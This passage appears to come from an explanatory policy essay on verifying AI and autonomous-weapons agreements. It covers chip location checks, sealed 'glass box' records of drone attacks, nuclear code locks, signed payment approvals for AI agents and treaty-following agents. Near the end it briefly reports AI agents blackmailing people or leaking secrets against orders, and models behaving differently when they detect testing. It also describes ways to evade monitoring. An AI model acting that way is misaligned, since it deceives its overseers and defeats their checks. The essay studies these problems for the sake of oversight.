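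The new recordings had a lower sampling rate and different filtering, which may explain some of the errors, but real inspectors would face similar differences between data centres. If they treated every such flag as a violation, a company that complied would get the same penalty as one that cheated, and would have no reason to comply.

### Laws on where chips are

Governments have made more progress on locating chips, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking them to China. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore goes there and back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make the chip's response arrive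 sooner, but anyone who extracted its secret key could have another device in Singapore respond in its place.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspections as established but invasive. It suggests that export controls could be used to test the monitoring that a later AI agreement would need.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use a method of this kind. The options include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives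 had told him privately that they could meet them. In mid-November, legislators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace the missing ones, so surprise visits would be much more useful.

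Nvidia has since acted without waiting for the law. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies each product's identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions about export controls in the Senate two days later.

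These measures would help inspectors look for hidden clusters, but they don't show what a chip is doing. A chip could stay in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it for a banned project. The checks also serve American export policy, which gives China a reason to distrust them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for chip tracking. A treaty would probably need location checks that China had helped to design.

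### Drones, small models and open weights

These checks would do little to verify a permission rule for weapons. A drone's targeting program can run on one small chip, and an army could train it with far fewer than thousands of AI chips. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. Inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves, which would risk exposing military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman describe.

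Inspectors have a better chance of checking military AI that runs in data centres. A system that ranks thousands of targets may run on the kinds of chips that inspectors can monitor, but an army would not want a rival to know where those chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which the army could move to a secret location after inspectors had verified them. The targeting system might still use too few chips for Baker and colleagues' methods to cover it.

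Open-weight models create a different gap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with such a server could run the model, remove any approval step and stay far below the scheme's threshold.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its Capabilities Index, counting from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

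An agreement could still cover open-weight models before their release, after which nobody could recall the copies. Companies train the leading open-weight models in large data centres, so inspectors could require an evaluation before a company published the weights, as long as its government had joined the agreement.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power can last indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the most advanced models and prepare defences before similar abilities spread. If open-weight developers stayed outside the agreement and the gap stayed within these estimates, governments would have roughly four to ten months to do this work.

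## Checking that a person gave permission

Monitoring a data centre can show how a company trained a model, but not whether an officer approved a drone's attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that flipping a software switch could be enough to let some weapons attack without a person's approval. Users can often switch off an AI agent's approval step just as easily.

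Inspectors could ask to read a drone's software, but armies would consider this far too intrusive. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong, the army could install a different version after they left. Altmann (2024) therefore concludes in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors have almost no way to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors can see a bomb bay or a mounting point for missiles. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up soon.

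Two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants to ban autonomous weapons, suggest checking whether a person authorized an attack instead of inspecting the weapon. Under their proposed treaty, a person would have to choose each target and decide to attack it, and the army would have to be able to prove this afterwards. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) offers this as an answer to people who favor a ban but think nobody could enforce it.

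### A sealed record of each attack

Armies already record attacks by remote-controlled drones. Gubrud and Altmann propose adding a device to each control console and each weapon, called a "glass box" because anyone could examine its hardware and software. When an operator orders an attack, the glass box would compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and store it with the time. The army would keep the record, and inspectors from an international organisation would collect only the hash and the time.

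Suppose an operator uses a drone to fire a missile at a military truck. The times below are invented, but the steps follow the proposal.

| Time | What happens | What the devices or inspectors keep |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The operator sees the truck, and the commander authorises an attack | The army's recorder saves the video, the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying both people |
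| 14:02:31 | The operator selects the truck and orders the attack | The console's glass box stores a hash of this record and the time |
| 14:02:33 | The drone fires | The drone's glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:02:34 | The console sends its hash and time to the drone | The drone's glass box stores them too |
| Next inspection | Inspectors visit the base | They copy the hashes and times |
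| Eight months later | Inspectors ask for the record of this attack | They compute its hash again and compare it with their copy |

If the hashes differ, the army has not handed over the original record. If the drone fired before the operator gave the order, the order cannot have caused the attack. If the drone's glass box does not contain the console's hash, the inspectors have no proof that the drone and console were in contact. The inspectors can also see what the operator saw and for how long, which could help them recognise the kind of nominal approval that probably preceded the Minab strike.

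Gubrud and Altmann want permission to involve more than pressing a button. They complain that the Pentagon's directive does not explain what an operator must do to "select" a target, so an operator shown only one group of targets might just say "Go". Under their rules, the operator would have to take a deliberate, unmistakable action. The commander would also have to hold fire unless they had enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An army that lets software propose its targets would find this very hard to accept. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, but these would still have to wait for a person's decision for as long as was safe.

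The proposal partly solves Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspections reveal too much to a rival. Inspectors would see the details of only some attacks, and only once those details no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is slightly too optimistic, because the stored times would show how often an army attacks. The delay also weakens deterrence, because a war may be over before inspectors find a violation.

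A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. The record could have been inaccurate from the start, and Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Governments might also try to evade the monitoring, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

Small attack drones pose another problem because they destroy themselves, and any glass box on board, when they hit their targets. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes. But jamming can block the transmission, so the records would be least complete in the battles where inspectors most needed them. Altmann acknowledges that these weapons need their own rules. In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, he was still calling on engineers to develop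 and test the glass boxes.

### How many records to check

Inspectors would not need to examine every attack. Suppose a share f of an army's attacks lacked permission, and inspectors choose k attacks at random. Each attack they choose has a probability of 1 − f of having had permission, so the probability that all k had it is (1 − f)^k. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore:

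1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of attacks lacked permission, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance, and for the 40 percent chance that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

| Attacks without permission | Checks for a 40% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 29 |
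| 1% | 51 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 511 | 2,995 |

As with checks on AI companies' records, these numbers hardly depend on the total, so random checks are fairly cheap.

The formula assumes that the records are complete and honest. If the army left its unapproved attacks out of the records, inspectors would find no violations however many records they checked. To find missing records, they would need to start from attacks that other people saw. Altmann suggests collecting witnesses' accounts and searching the internet. If witnesses reported 50 drone strikes and the army had sealed records of only 48, it would have to explain the other two.

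The formula also assumes that inspectors judge every record correctly. If they recognised only half of the unapproved attacks in their sample, their 95 percent chance of finding one would fall to 78 percent. Mistaking approved attacks for unapproved ones could do more damage. If an army obeyed the rule perfectly but faulty equipment spoiled 1 percent of its records, inspectors making 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record, the same as if the army broke the rule 1 percent of the time. They would have to investigate each bad record, because a single one would not prove cheating.

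Random checks are also likely to miss a rare but important violation. If an army removed human approval for just one attack in 10,000, perhaps the opening strike of a war, 300 checks would have only a 3 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would also need the right to demand the record of any attack that looked suspicious. Altmann's examples are a reaction that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the army could plausibly have operators for.

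### Code locks on nuclear weapons

A record can show that no one gave permission, but only after the attack. A **permissive action link**, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code, can prevent an attack without permission. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, and they are the best precedent for building a permission rule into hardware.

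At the time, the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in late 1960 and recommended electronic devices to improve control. At one base, an allied pilot was sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a deranged person might fire one.

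Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stopping a deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a battle
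- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

The locks available in 1962 could not fully achieve the last of these. Later versions disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes. Wiesner estimated that the plan Kennedy chose would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964, but the military did not finish fitting the locks until about 1976.

The United States adopted the locks without a treaty because they made its own weapons safer. They also added little delay. Wiesner pointed out that headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire, and that any real control already required such an order. Military leaders resisted at first but later accepted the locks, partly because they could then spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, and still control them. Other nuclear states have had similar worries about their own forces.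 In April 1961, France detonated a nuclear device in Algeria during a revolt by its generals, reportedly to keep the rebels from seizing it.

Other states could verify very little of this. If the United States had shown a Soviet inspector a locked bomb, the inspector would still not have known who held the code. Wiesner noted that commanders at any level could hold it, and that headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, leaving the weapon as ready to use as before it was locked. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that in the 1970s the unlock code for American land-based missiles was eight zeros. The US Air Force has denied this, but a rival could not have told who was right by inspecting the lock.

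An army could build a similar lock into a drone, so that the drone could not fire without a new code from an officer for each attack. This would serve the army's own interests by protecting the drone against hackers, thieves and faulty software. But it would do little to assure a rival that a person had approved each attack, because the army would hold the codes and could let a program enter them, which the lock could not detect. The drone would also need a working radio link for every attack. The US Navy left its submarines' missiles without such locks for decades, partly because it is hard to communicate with a submarine.

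### Signed approvals for payments by AI agents

Companies have begun to build comparable checks for AI agents that shop. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). Today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy", according to the protocol's website.

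AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a user can sign a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. The signature uses a cryptographic key, so a shop or bank can detect any later change to the mandate. If the user is present (a "human in the loop"), they see the final purchase, such as a pair of shoes for €84, and sign for exactly that.

If the user will not be present, they sign a set of limits in advance, which might allow the agent to buy a certain jacket if the price falls below €100 by Friday. When the agent finds it for €95, it signs for the purchase itself and shows the shop the user's limits. The shop must check that the purchase falls within them, and would have to refuse one for €105. This arrangement is closer to the Geneva draft of December 2025, under which a commander would set limits on a mission without approving each attack.

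The protocol treats the AI agent as a potential attacker. Users must therefore sign on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary code with predictable results must do all the checking. Both precautions would also suit a military permission rule, because they stop an AI that requests approval from controlling what the approver sees or deciding whether the approval is valid.

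Signed approvals also provide evidence in later disputes. Google and Mastercard have offered AP2 and a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, writes that Verifiable Intent would let banks, card networks and shops check what a user approved without relying on one company's private logs.

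A person's approval is easier to check for a payment than for an attack because the parties to a payment have different interests. The shop, the bank and the user can each keep evidence of the approval, and each could lose money if the approval is false. An army controls the operator, the console, the weapon and the full record, so inspectors depend on it for nearly everything except the hashes. A law requiring a person's approval for large payments by AI agents could therefore use something like AP2, but a treaty on weapons would need much more.

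A signature on a payment approval does not show that the user read it, so approval fatigue is still possible. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an advance approval unless the shop or bank has rejected the first attempt, but it makes the agent responsible for following this rule, which is a weak safeguard if the agent may be an attacker. AP2 also covers only purchases, so an agent could still delete a company's files without a signed approval.

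### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would make the agent itself enforce the rule. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that generally obey their government but refuse any action that would breach a named treaty.

Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on hospitals, and an intelligence officer tells an AI agent to break into a server. The agent learns that the server belongs to a company that manages hospital records. It finds the relevant article of the treaty, considers what it could mean, and looks up any rulings on similar cases. It then estimates how likely the break-in is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

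Such agents could be useful because ordinary ones may be too obedient. A soldier or spy may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, while an AI agent loyal only to its government would probably do neither. It might even break a treaty without being ordered to, if it expected its government to benefit. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

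Somebody has to decide what the treaty means, and one option is for agents to do so using the usual rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They would have to read the treaty's words in their ordinary meaning and in light of its purpose, and consider how states have applied it. But each government would probably want its agents to choose interpretations that favour it. Governments could also publish large amounts of misleading material online to influence what the models learn. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a pro-Russian network that produced up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently for this purpose. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims of this kind at least a third of the time.

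The other option is for the treaty to set up a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. It could rule on cases before they arose, and people would keep the final say. This seems safer because both sides' agents would have to follow the same rulings, but governments might leave the treaty if the tribunal's interpretations moved too far from what they had agreed to.

A permission rule would need less interpretation than most treaties. An authorised officer either has or has not signed an approval for a particular target, and ordinary code could check the signature more reliably than a language model. The agent would need legal judgement mainly to decide whether the rule applied, such as whether shutting down a port's computers counted as one of Bessent's "major military actions".

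Another state would also need to know that the agents were built this way. The article suggests checking that data centres run an approved, unmodified model, or connecting every agent to a certified server that randomly audits its legal reasoning. Both methods require access to a rival's most sensitive systems, and neither would reveal unrestricted agents running elsewhere.

The two states could also test an agent together before approving it. By the same sampling formula, if the agent handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a breach, the states can be about 95 percent confident that it would breach the treaty in fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases. But these estimates hold only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the tests, and researchers have found that some models change their behaviour when they detect that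 they are being tested.

*Treaty-Following AI* calls current agents "likely still too brittle, unreliable, and technically limited" for this role. A lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. They received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

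It is less certain that a model will apply the law it knows. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, two American law professors, found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law but did not use it to reach their own answers. A model's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it decided. In other tests, agents blackmailed people or leaked secrets despite direct orders not to. The Hugging Face hack suggests that developers had not solved this problem by summer 2026.

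Even a small error rate could produce many violations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a year that raise a question under the treaty, and 99 percent of them are correct. It would make ten wrong decisions a year, and a government with 1,000 such agents would make 10,000. Some of these would be unnecessary refusals rather than breaches. Agents working in teams could add to the total if each judged its own step lawful but the steps together broke the treaty.

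People in armies and governments break rules too, so states might tolerate some errors by AI agents. But a rival could not easily tell an agent's mistake from a violation its government had ordered. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends that states accept legal responsibility for their agents' actions in both cases, so that no government could escape blame by saying its AI had acted alone.
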